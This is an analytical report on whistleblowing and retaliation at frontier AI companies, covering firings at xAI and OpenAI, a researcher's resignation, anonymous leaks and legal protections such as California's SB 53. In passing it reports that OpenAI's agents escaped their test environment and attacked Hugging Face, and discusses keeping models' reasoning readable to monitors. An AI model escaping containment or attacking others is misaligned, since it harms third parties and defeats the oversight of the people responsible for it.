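Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, claiming that xAI had fired him the previous September for raising safety concerns. He alleges that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

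Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected Kim's proposals. He says Ba fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. If his account is right, the case resembles that of Nancy Kusen at the Defense Logistics Agency, whose managers had more to lose from her report than the agency did.

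xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment, so only Kim's side of the story is public. His lawyers also had a reason to describe the danger in terms of unlawful acts, because he was suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Their wording may therefore be a poor guide to how likely he thought a catastrophe was. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had announced a week before the suit that Kim was its new president.

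### Dismissals at OpenAI over confidential information

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims he was really fired for taking security concerns to the company's board.

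A similar dispute in October 2026 involved three researchers who had described the danger in much stronger terms. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a 2025 paper on "chain of thought", the notes that an AI model writes while working through a problem. They argued that developers should preserve these notes because people can read them to see how a model makes decisions. In the summer of 2026, they were among several people who worried that companies would switch to designs that write down less of their reasoning.

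Balesni shared an outside proposal against such designs with colleagues in a channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. He later helped write a similar proposal inside the company and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, called the race toward self-improving AI extremely dangerous.

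In September a news site published design details of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal reports that its security team asked three employees to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site.

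| Employee | Employee's account | Company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI, April 2024) | Fired on a pretext after raising security concerns with the board | Fired for leaking information |
| Kim (xAI, September 2025) | Fired for pressing for safety measures | No immediate comment |
| Balesni (OpenAI, October 2026) | Told he spoke too much to outside safety organizations; never shared company secrets | Broke clear policies on sensitive information |
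| Korbak (OpenAI, October 2026) | Told he was fired for how he communicated with METR; received nothing in writing | Same |
| Wang (OpenAI, October 2026) | Told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, to which she had asked the company to end her access | Same, but says the access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told staff in an internal memo that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni said part of him hoped the firing was only the result of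 a badly run investigation.

The three had permission for some of what they did. OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, and Balesni says the company had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt. But OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, and permission to talk to someone did not by itself allow them to share everything.

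OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner its specific reasons for firing him, and he made them public. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks this made the company look worse and may explain why it said so little in 2026. If so, an employer may learn from one dispute to give fewer reasons in the next, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a dismissal was retaliation.

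A company can also retaliate while enforcing a real rule. Suppose that 30% of employees have broken some confidentiality policy, and that the company catches and fires every violator it investigates. If it investigates 2% of ordinary employees but 50% of those who have criticized its safety practices, it will fire 0.6% of the first group and 15% of the second. Everyone fired would have broken the policy, but critics would be 25 times as likely to lose their jobs. Publishing the evidence against the three would show whether they broke a rule, but not whether OpenAI would have investigated other staff as closely.

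The three asked OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, and later announced it had run a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

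In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The lawsuit shows that OpenAI had a lot at stake in what outsiders learned about the attack, but the company had itself invited METR to investigate, so it's not clear that it wanted to punish people for helping.

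### Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts had nearly 76 million views within hours.

Coxon had first taken his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic. He decided that even that job would make him complicit, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*.

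Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, responded in an unusually friendly way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he thought current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Hubinger and Marks both spoke publicly while working at Anthropic, and neither seems to have suffered for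 it.

According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon doesn't call himself a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private. But Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing doesn't require revealing a secret, so a former employee who tells the public that a company's conduct is irresponsible, in the hope that someone will stop it, probably meets it.

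A company can more easily accuse an employee of breaking a rule for sharing a document than for giving a general opinion about risk. But general statements are less useful to a regulator, who needs to know what a particular company has done. US lawmakers from both parties responded to Coxon with calls for regulation, and the New York City Council invited him to testify in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

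### Anonymous disclosures

Many insiders speak to journalists anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarizes 16 such cases from March 2025 to February 2026, chosen from 30 that AIWI tracked.

| Allegation | Insiders | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut safety testing of its main models from months to days | Eight people, including a tester | METR corroborated the account; congressional scrutiny |
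| Meta's rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | One employee | Meta revised the rules; 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
| xAI staff saw users request child sexual abuse material, and xAI reported none to the US clearing house in 2024 | More than 30 current and former workers | Criminal investigations and regulatory action in several countries |
| OpenAI became more guarded about research showing that AI harms the economy | Four people | Press coverage; at least two researchers had already quit |

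The allegation about OpenAI's testing comes closest to concerning catastrophic risk, because testers said they had found some dangerous abilities only two months into an earlier six-month test. Most of the other allegations concern harm to children, military contracts, finances or the conduct of executives. These may be serious, but together the allegations provide little evidence of how companies react to a warning of mass death.

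In four of the 16 cases, the sources included government officials, federal employees or leaders of non-profits, who weren't company insiders. The stories also may not have caused the outcomes that followed them. AIWI notes, for example, that French police raided xAI's offices days after one of them, but police are unlikely to have planned a raid that quickly in response to a newspaper article.

The summaries contain almost no information about retaliation against the sources, because their identities aren't public. They do show that employers try to identify them. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to leaked information. Such tools should worry anonymous sources, since Miceli's survey of auditors suggested that people identified after complaining anonymously fare worse than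 those who complain openly.

### What the collections include and leave out

AIWI's *Case Studies* adds six named cases to the 16 anonymous ones, for a total of 22. AIWI found more than 70 cases and published those most relevant to AI safety or to frontier AI developers. It asked the whistleblowers to comment on the drafts but did not contact the companies. The named cases other than Kokotajlo's are described below.

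| Whistleblower | Concern | Channel | Outcome listed by AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | AI tools for authoritarian surveillance | Inside, then outside | Google ended the product |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | Inside, then outside | Changes to internal policy and structure |
| Frances Haugen, Meta | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Outside | Influence on EU and UK laws |
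| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety of driver-assistance features | Inside, then outside | Recall of two million vehicles; two court wins for Krupski |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent images from an image generator | Inside, then outside | Changes to the product; Jones still works there |

Four of the six named whistleblowers reported inside their companies before going outside, much like the federal employees and Westin's corporate whistleblowers. AIWI also reports that every case had some effect on the company, but a complaint that changed nothing would probably never have become well known enough for AIWI to include.

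AIWI's comparison between named and anonymous cases has a similar problem. It found more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named cases in nearly a decade, and presents this as a sign that anonymous reporting has become more common. But a newspaper story quoting unnamed insiders counts as an anonymous disclosure, while a named case requires someone to go public, which is a much higher bar, so the totals measure different things. The collection's own counts also differ, with six anonymous cases at OpenAI and five at xAI in the overview but seven and six in the detailed list.

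The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, covers whistleblowing in an index that compares AI companies on safety. Its reviewers look for public reports of whistleblowers, retaliation and restrictive agreements at each company. The index includes disputes unrelated to AI safety, such as those of a Google Cloud director who said he suffered for reporting his supervisor's drinking and an Alibaba employee fired after she accused her manager of sexual assault. These cases may still show how a company treats people who complain.

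The institute found no new whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI in the months after its summer 2025 index. AIWI lists one from that September and October, when OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits that had criticized it, and one of its employees objected publicly. The two organizations evidently disagree about what counts as a case.

Public records also lag behind events. The institute's late 2025 entry for xAI describes a leak about a project that recorded employees' faces, but does not mention Kim. He says xAI had already fired him by then, but he didn't sue until the following June. The institute found no public cases for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their staff may have no concerns to report, or may be too afraid to report them.

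### What insiders expect from internal channels

Evidence about what AI company employees expect to happen if they raise concerns comes mainly from interviews and public statements, because nobody surveys random samples of them as the Merit Systems Protection Board does with civil servants. Campaigners who have interviewed current and former insiders say that many don't know about, understand or trust their company's reporting procedures. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected an official report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

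Subtle consequences can still deter people. In the formula p × S > r × C, a 50% chance of a stalled career, which an employee rates as a harm of 20, counts as much as a 10% chance of a dismissal rated at 100. These interviews don't show how common such fears are, though, because the campaigners have not said how many people they interviewed, and employees who trust the internal channels have less reason to talk to them.

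Employees also have little information for estimating p, the chance that a report will work. AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and lists only OpenAI as having published its whistleblowing policy and system in full. None of the six publishes figures on how many reports it receives and what it does about them. Anthropic promised in late 2025 to publish its policy.

OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the company's reporting channels run through its legal department, which would also defend OpenAI if a dispute went to court. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

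The dismissals at OpenAI may have made people there more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would not tell outside evaluators what was really happening. The three have an interest in saying this, but the fear is reasonable if employees can't tell which conversations are allowed. Korbak wanted clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever account of the firings is true.

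### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

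Their leaders came to share the general idea. After Coxon resigned, both Amodei and Altman publicly supported pacing.

It is doubtful whether signing the letter was whistleblowing. The signatories belonged to the organizations concerned and addressed governments, which could act. But they complained about the speed of the whole industry and did not disclose a specific act by any company. Near and Miceli's definition excludes people who only suggest a better way of doing something acceptable. Under that definition, a signatory might count as a whistleblower only if they thought the current pace was wrong, not just unwise.

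Large numbers of signatories matter mainly because they reduce the risk to each one. A company can fire three people, but if it fired everyone who had signed, it might lose nearly a tenth of its staff, including some who would be very hard to replace. Signing also reveals no secrets, so the company has no obvious rule to enforce. This protection covers only signing, not later giving a regulator evidence about a model.

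Employer approval makes a bigger difference. Near and Miceli treat internal complaints as whistleblowing partly because they challenge management's authority, and a request that the chief executive supports hardly challenges it. Someone who signed before knowing the company's position took more risk than someone who signed afterwards. But approval of a general principle may not protect an employee who asks the company to slow down a specific product.

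Wang's dismissal is weak evidence that signing the letter was dangerous. If 9% of staff had signed and the firings had nothing to do with the letter, the chance that at least one of three dismissed employees was a signatory would be 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. The chance would be higher for three safety researchers, who were presumably more likely than most staff to sign.

Unlike individual complaints, the letter kept outsiders from dismissing the concern as the opinion of a few disgruntled people. But it gave them nothing to check, and the signatories could not control whether governments acted. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the US needed, and China accused American executives of fearmongering.

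### Did graver allegations meet harsher responses?

The cases in which employees described how grave the danger was show no clear pattern.

| Employee | Danger as the employee described it | Channel | Still employed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Poor security | Board | Yes | Dismissal |
| Kim | Unlawful acts, up to the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Managers | Yes | Dismissal |
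| Nanda | Could lead to human extinction | Open letter | Yes | Kept his job |
| Hubinger | More than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade | Public statement | Yes | Kept his job |
| Balesni | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Colleagues, a board member, outside researchers, public posts | Yes | Dismissal |
| Coxon | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Managers, then public posts | No, had resigned | Chief executive largely agreed |

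Hubinger and Balesni gave almost the same estimate of the same catastrophe, but Hubinger kept his job and Balesni didn't, so the severity of the claim can't explain the difference. They worked for different companies, and OpenAI suspected Balesni of passing on confidential information. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests that OpenAI tolerated general criticism, at least until the autumn.

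The dismissed employees had also objected to things their own employers could change. Aschenbrenner complained about OpenAI's security, Kim about the lack of safeguards on Grok, and Balesni and Korbak about model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to monitor. The employees who kept their jobs had mostly described dangers from the whole industry. This fits Near and Miceli's prediction that retaliation depends on how much an employer needs the practice an employee objects to, since a company loses little when its staff say that AI in general is dangerous. The pattern would also fit OpenAI's account that it fired its three employees for what they shared, because specific concerns are harder to discuss with outsiders without revealing secrets.

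There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations. The five dismissals came from only three decisions, since OpenAI fired three people on one day after a single investigation. If one of those decisions had a legitimate reason, only two would remain as evidence for the apparent pattern.

Finding more dismissals would not necessarily show retaliation. Suppose that AI companies dismiss 4% of their staff each year for ordinary reasons. About 14 of the 1,386 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" would then lose their jobs within three months of signing, even if no employer cared about the letter. A list of all 14 could look alarming, and readers would need a comparison with people who didn't sign to see that the dismissal rate was normal.

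The known cases at AI companies include almost no minor complaints, which are also rare in other samples of known whistleblowers. Nobody can therefore say whether an employee who warns of a catastrophe is at greater risk of retaliation than one who reports a small mistake.

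## What protects people who report when the stakes are high?

The most promising protection in a high-stakes case is someone outside the company who can act on the report. Once that person has the evidence, the employer gains much less by silencing whoever supplied it. Anonymity, rewards, support from colleagues and bans on retaliation can all help, but most of them weaken when the wrongdoing is serious and the employer depends on it. Hardly anyone has tested these measures in such cases, so the argument for each relies on evidence from more ordinary wrongdoing.

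### Laws against retaliation

Congress banned reprisals against federal whistleblowers in 1978 and passed a second law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, in 1989. In 1999 Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan examined whether changes in the law had protected federal employees. The Merit Systems Protection Board's surveys show little sign that they had, since perceived retaliation rose slightly between 1980 and 1983 and barely changed between 1992 and 2010.

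This doesn't prove that the laws failed, because a law that works may also encourage people at greater risk to report. Suppose management would retaliate against 10% of secure employees who report and 50% of vulnerable ones, and that 50 secure and 10 vulnerable employees report. Ten of the 60 suffer retaliation, or 17%. A new law then cuts the risks to 6% and 30%, and another 40 vulnerable employees report. Now 18 of 100 suffer retaliation, a slightly higher rate, even though reporting has become safer for both groups.

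A ban on retaliation works by making punishment more expensive, so the expected penalty has to exceed what the employer saves by punishing. In the earlier example of the multinational that pays bribes and has no legal substitute, punishing the employee saved the company $2 million, so a law that added $3 million to the expected cost of punishment would protect that employee. If exposure would cost $100 million and the offices were too valuable to close, punishment would save $9 million, and the same law would not protect the employee.

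Slow enforcement weakens a ban further. US law forbids retaliation against people who raise air-safety concerns, and the Department of Labor investigates complaints of retaliation. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, report that the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Three more years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died by suicide during that process. Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for AI whistleblowers, want to let complainants go to federal court if the department hasn't decided their case within 180 days.

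California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, addresses some of these problems. An employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. That could matter in disputes like those at OpenAI, which says it fired people for breaking confidentiality rules. A developer that looked for a breach only because someone had complained might struggle to show that it would have found one otherwise.

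A judge can also order temporary relief early in the case, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues out of reporting. The employee can recover legal fees, but compensation for lost earnings or emotional distress is less certain. Two whistleblower lawyers point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide for either. An employee might still claim them under other state laws.

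### Thirty well-known cases

The study of high-stakes whistleblowing most relevant to AI policy is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, drawing mostly on interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about it.

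The figures are ranges where some cases were unclear. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and 3 more may have, so the range is 57–67%.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
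| Person sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organization | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organization | At least 83% |
| Person had a moral motive | At least 87% |

The retaliation rate is well above the 36% among identified federal employees in 2010, but the dismissal rate is well below the 69% among the known whistleblowers Rothschild interviewed.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample overrepresents famous cases and contains only reports that succeeded. They think the 13% who sought anonymity is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, since a named person makes a better news story. They are more confident about the move from internal to external reporting, because research without this bias found the same pattern. Their sample also can't show whether more serious wrongdoing brought worse treatment, because it contains few minor cases for comparison.

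Fear of retaliation discouraged 43–83% of these people, and doubt that anyone would act discouraged 40–83%. The ranges are wide because the sources seldom described either concern. Everyone in the sample reported anyway, so the figures don't show which concern keeps more people silent.

Beri and Baker want governments to set up an AI whistleblower office modelled on the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They make ten proposals.

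| Purpose | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Pay a large share of the penalty; make penalties high enough that breaking the law doesn't pay |
| Protection | Ban retaliation, ideally without waiting for complaints; offer witness protection after threats of violence |
| Anonymity | Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or online platform; secure the office against hackers |
| Handling tips | Give the office enough staff and money |
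| Trust and advice | Publicize the office and require training about it; win endorsements from officials and industry leaders; advise people who are unsure whether to report |

Another proposal is special visas for informants abroad, who might know about smuggled AI chips. The proposals are sensible, but some go beyond what the 30 cases can support. Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, and only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

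### Anonymity and deniability

Anonymity should protect people even when the employer badly wants to silence them, but it is hard to keep. All four people in Beri and Baker's sample who wanted anonymity had it at first, but two later lost it. In a high-stakes case, few people may know about the danger, and the employer has more reason to search for the source.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporter on its investigation every month and tell its directors and officers about reports every quarter, except those a report accuses. These duties partly address the concern that reporting is futile, because they make it harder for one manager to bury a complaint, but they don't require the company to fix the problem.

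Hiding the name on a report may not protect the person who made it. If an auditor arrives soon after three people learned of a problem, the company can guess that one of them complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes a way to limit what an employer can learn from audits. It assumes the worst case, in which the employer knows the auditor's method and almost everything else, but not whether a particular report exists.

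Their guarantee concerns any rule the employer might use to decide, from the pattern of audits, that someone filed that report:

chance of concluding "yes" when the report exists ≤ chance of concluding "yes" when it doesn't + δ

The auditor chooses δ (delta), and a smaller δ gives more protection. If δ is 0.1 and the employer's rule would produce a false accusation 20% of the time, it can produce a correct one at most 30% of the time. An employer that began with even odds could raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

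To protect people who report, the auditor counts the reports about each company or team, adds random noise to each count, audits whichever has the highest total, and then resets that count to zero. A simpler method, based on the idea behind Chassang and Padró i Miquel's random interventions, is to sometimes ignore the reports and choose what to audit at random. Richter and Kusner prove that with this method, the auditor would have to choose at random almost every time to give the same protection.

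The main drawback is that some audits go to the wrong company. The formula gives these figures for the first of 12 planned audits, when there are two companies to choose between and δ is 0.1.

| How many more reports one company has | Noisy counts: chance of auditing the other company | Random choice: chance of auditing the other company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | At least 40% |
| 5 | 26% | At least 40% |
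| 10 | 10% | At least 40% |
| 20 | Under 1% | At least 40% |

Noisy counts work well when many people complain, but a single report is barely more informative than a coin toss. An early warning of a rare disaster may well come from one person. An employee who knows this has less reason to believe that reporting will work.

The method could also make audits less credible, an effect Richter and Kusner don't measure. If any company might be audited by chance, an audit is weaker evidence that an insider reported wrongdoing. That protects the insider, but it also lets the company tell its board or the public that it was simply picked at random.

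The guarantee covers a single report. If one person files several reports, the limit is δ times the number of reports, so at δ = 0.1 Nancy Kusen's 26 letters would have given a limit of 2.6, and any limit above 1 guarantees nothing. The method also can't help if the auditor leaks the reports, if company records show who opened a document, or if the audit is so narrow that it points to one team. Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations.

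### Someone outside who can act

In the bribery example, the company's best option was to stop paying bribes once a regulator had the evidence, even though it had no legal substitute for them. An outside recipient can therefore help most where internal reporting is weakest. The shift toward outside reporting in Beri and Baker's cases fits this, but every report in their sample eventually succeeded, so it can't show how often outside reports fail.

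Managers may still want to punish someone who reports to an outside body, out of revenge or to warn other staff. Thiokol, for example, sidelined Boisjoly and McDonald after they had testified to the Challenger commission.

The recipient also needs enough time and expertise to judge the report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say its whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff, or about 500 to 830 tips per person. An office for AI reports would probably receive far fewer, but each could require a judgment about what a model might do. Wilson and colleagues think that government agencies have too few technical staff for this.

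Employees also have to know that the recipient exists. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have broken confidentiality agreements.

That fear is partly justified. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, US law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover an employee who discloses a trade secret because they think a lawful model is dangerous. Wilson and colleagues think the result of a safety test may not count as a trade secret, so such an employee might still be able to describe the result without revealing how the model works.

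### Financial rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. An award of that size would cover the $4 million in shares that the AI engineer in the earlier example gave up by leaving.

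Few informants receive anything, however. The SEC gave awards to 47 people in 2024, about one for every 530 tips it received. Many of the tips were no doubt worthless, so a well-documented one has a much better chance. The amounts also vary with politics. The law firm Debevoise, which advises employers, reports in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

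Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. They consider two objections. Rewards might attract false tips, but this matters little if the office seldom penalizes innocent companies. Rewards might also weaken people's moral motives, and the experiments conflict on whether they do. Heyes and Kapur's point that the best policy depends on why people report applies to rewards too.

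For a catastrophic risk, the main problem is that an informant is paid only if the report leads to a penalty. A reward of R changes the observer's condition for reporting to

p × (S + R) > r × C

For the employer that depends on the wrongdoing, a report had a 0.1 chance of stopping it (p), and the observer valued stopping it at 60 (S). The chance of retaliation was 0.6 (r), and the harm from it was 30 (C). A reward paid only if the report succeeds would have to exceed 120, twice the value the observer places on stopping the wrongdoing. If p were 0.4, the observer would report without any reward, because the expected benefit of 24 would exceed the expected harm of 18. So a reward adds least where the employer is most likely to defeat the report.

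A large reward also requires a large penalty, since the reward is a share of it. SB 53 offers no reward, and its penalties go up to $1 million per violation. A 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, so the engineer who lost $4 million would need 14 violations at the maximum penalty to break even. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive more than 30% unless penalties are high. The share must stay below 100%, or an employee and employer could break the law together, pay the penalty and split the reward.

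### Support from colleagues and managers

Support from other people seems to protect whistleblowers in ordinary cases, but it is hard to get when a whole team's work is in question. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, 47–77% of whistleblowers faced social pressure against reporting, such as a culture that strongly discouraged it. Beri and Baker expect this pressure to be strong in AI, where many researchers know each other.

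Wilson and colleagues describe how ten Boeing employees came forward after the death of Joshua Dean, another whistleblower at the company. Each had seen hazards without knowing about the other employees. If they had complained together, Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss them one at a time. Anonymity can prevent this, because people who report anonymously can't find each other. An outside office that received all ten reports could notice, without revealing any names, that they described related problems.

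SB 53 gives little protection to an employee who wants to discuss a concern with colleagues before reporting it. It protects a report to a colleague only if that colleague also works on safety risks and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Asking a friend on another team whether a test result looks alarming probably isn't protected.

Managers can offer support more easily than colleagues can. Debevoise advises companies to investigate quickly, keep the reporter's name from anyone who doesn't need it, and explain the reasons for a decision the reporter dislikes. It recommends this partly to keep frustrated employees from reporting externally, a risk that gives even a reluctant employer some reason to listen. But an explanation is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks the decision could kill people.

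### What AI employees can rely on

No single law protects everyone who works on frontier AI. The main laws differ in whom they cover, what a whistleblower must believe, and whom the whistleblower may tell.

| Law | Who is covered | Required belief | Whom they may tell | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | In force |
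| California's general law | Public and private employees | Reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law | A government agency or someone inside the company who can act | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Reasonable belief in a broken law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | In force |
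| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law | An internal channel or public authority; the public in limited circumstances | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Reasonable belief in a security weakness, a broken federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The government or someone inside the company | Not enacted |

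SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Kappes (2025), in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. Even inside those companies, its protection for people who report a danger is narrow. It excludes contractors, whom an earlier draft covered, and engineers who train a model but have no responsibility for safety risks.

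California's general law still protects those outside that group when they report any legal violation. SB 53 makes the general law more useful, because it lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. An employee can then point to a broken commitment without proving that disaster is likely, much as Galatis could point to the Millstone plant's licence. However, this also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague.

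Protection under the EU's rules also depends on a breach. Richter and Kusner note that the EU's AI Act extends the protection of the whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to do this would itself be a breach. Each member state has its own law to carry out the directive, and the details vary.

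New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's general law already protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

Most of these protections don't cover reports to journalists or independent safety organizations. The new protections in SB 53's text cover only reports to officials and inside the company, although Bloomberg Government's article says the law protects employees who speak publicly. Bullock and Arnold say the federal bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either. A researcher would therefore need the company's permission to share confidential concerns with an outside evaluator such as METR. Some of the people OpenAI dismissed were in trouble for sharing concerns this way.

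Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, and a successful claimant could get reinstatement, back pay and damages.

The bill has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). No House committee had amended or voted on the companion bill by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

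Another federal bill could weaken the California law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include employee protection, but violations of transparency rules are one of the two things SB 53 lets safety staff report, so removing those rules would narrow their protection. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

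### Early warnings below the threshold

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

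Serious dangers can fall outside this definition. LawAI gives the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives. A model that seemed likely to cause 40 deaths wouldn't count either, however strong the evidence.

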